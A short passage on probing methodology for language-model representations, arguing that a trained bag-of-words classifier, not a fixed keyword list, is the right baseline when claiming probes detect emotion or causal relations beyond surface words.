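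The baseline also has to be a trained classifier. *Whether, Not Which (2026)* tested whether probes could detect emotion from language models' vectors for clinical vignettes written without emotional key words. The probes reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99, and the paper concludes that the models weren't detecting key words, because the texts contained almost no words from a standard list of emotional words. But a fixed list can miss words that a trained classifier would use. For example, "funeral" doesn't name an emotion, but a classifier could learn to associate it with sadness. Similarly, in relation classification, a trained bag-of-words model could still use "radiation" and "from" after "caused", "resulted" and every other obvious causal verb had been deleted.
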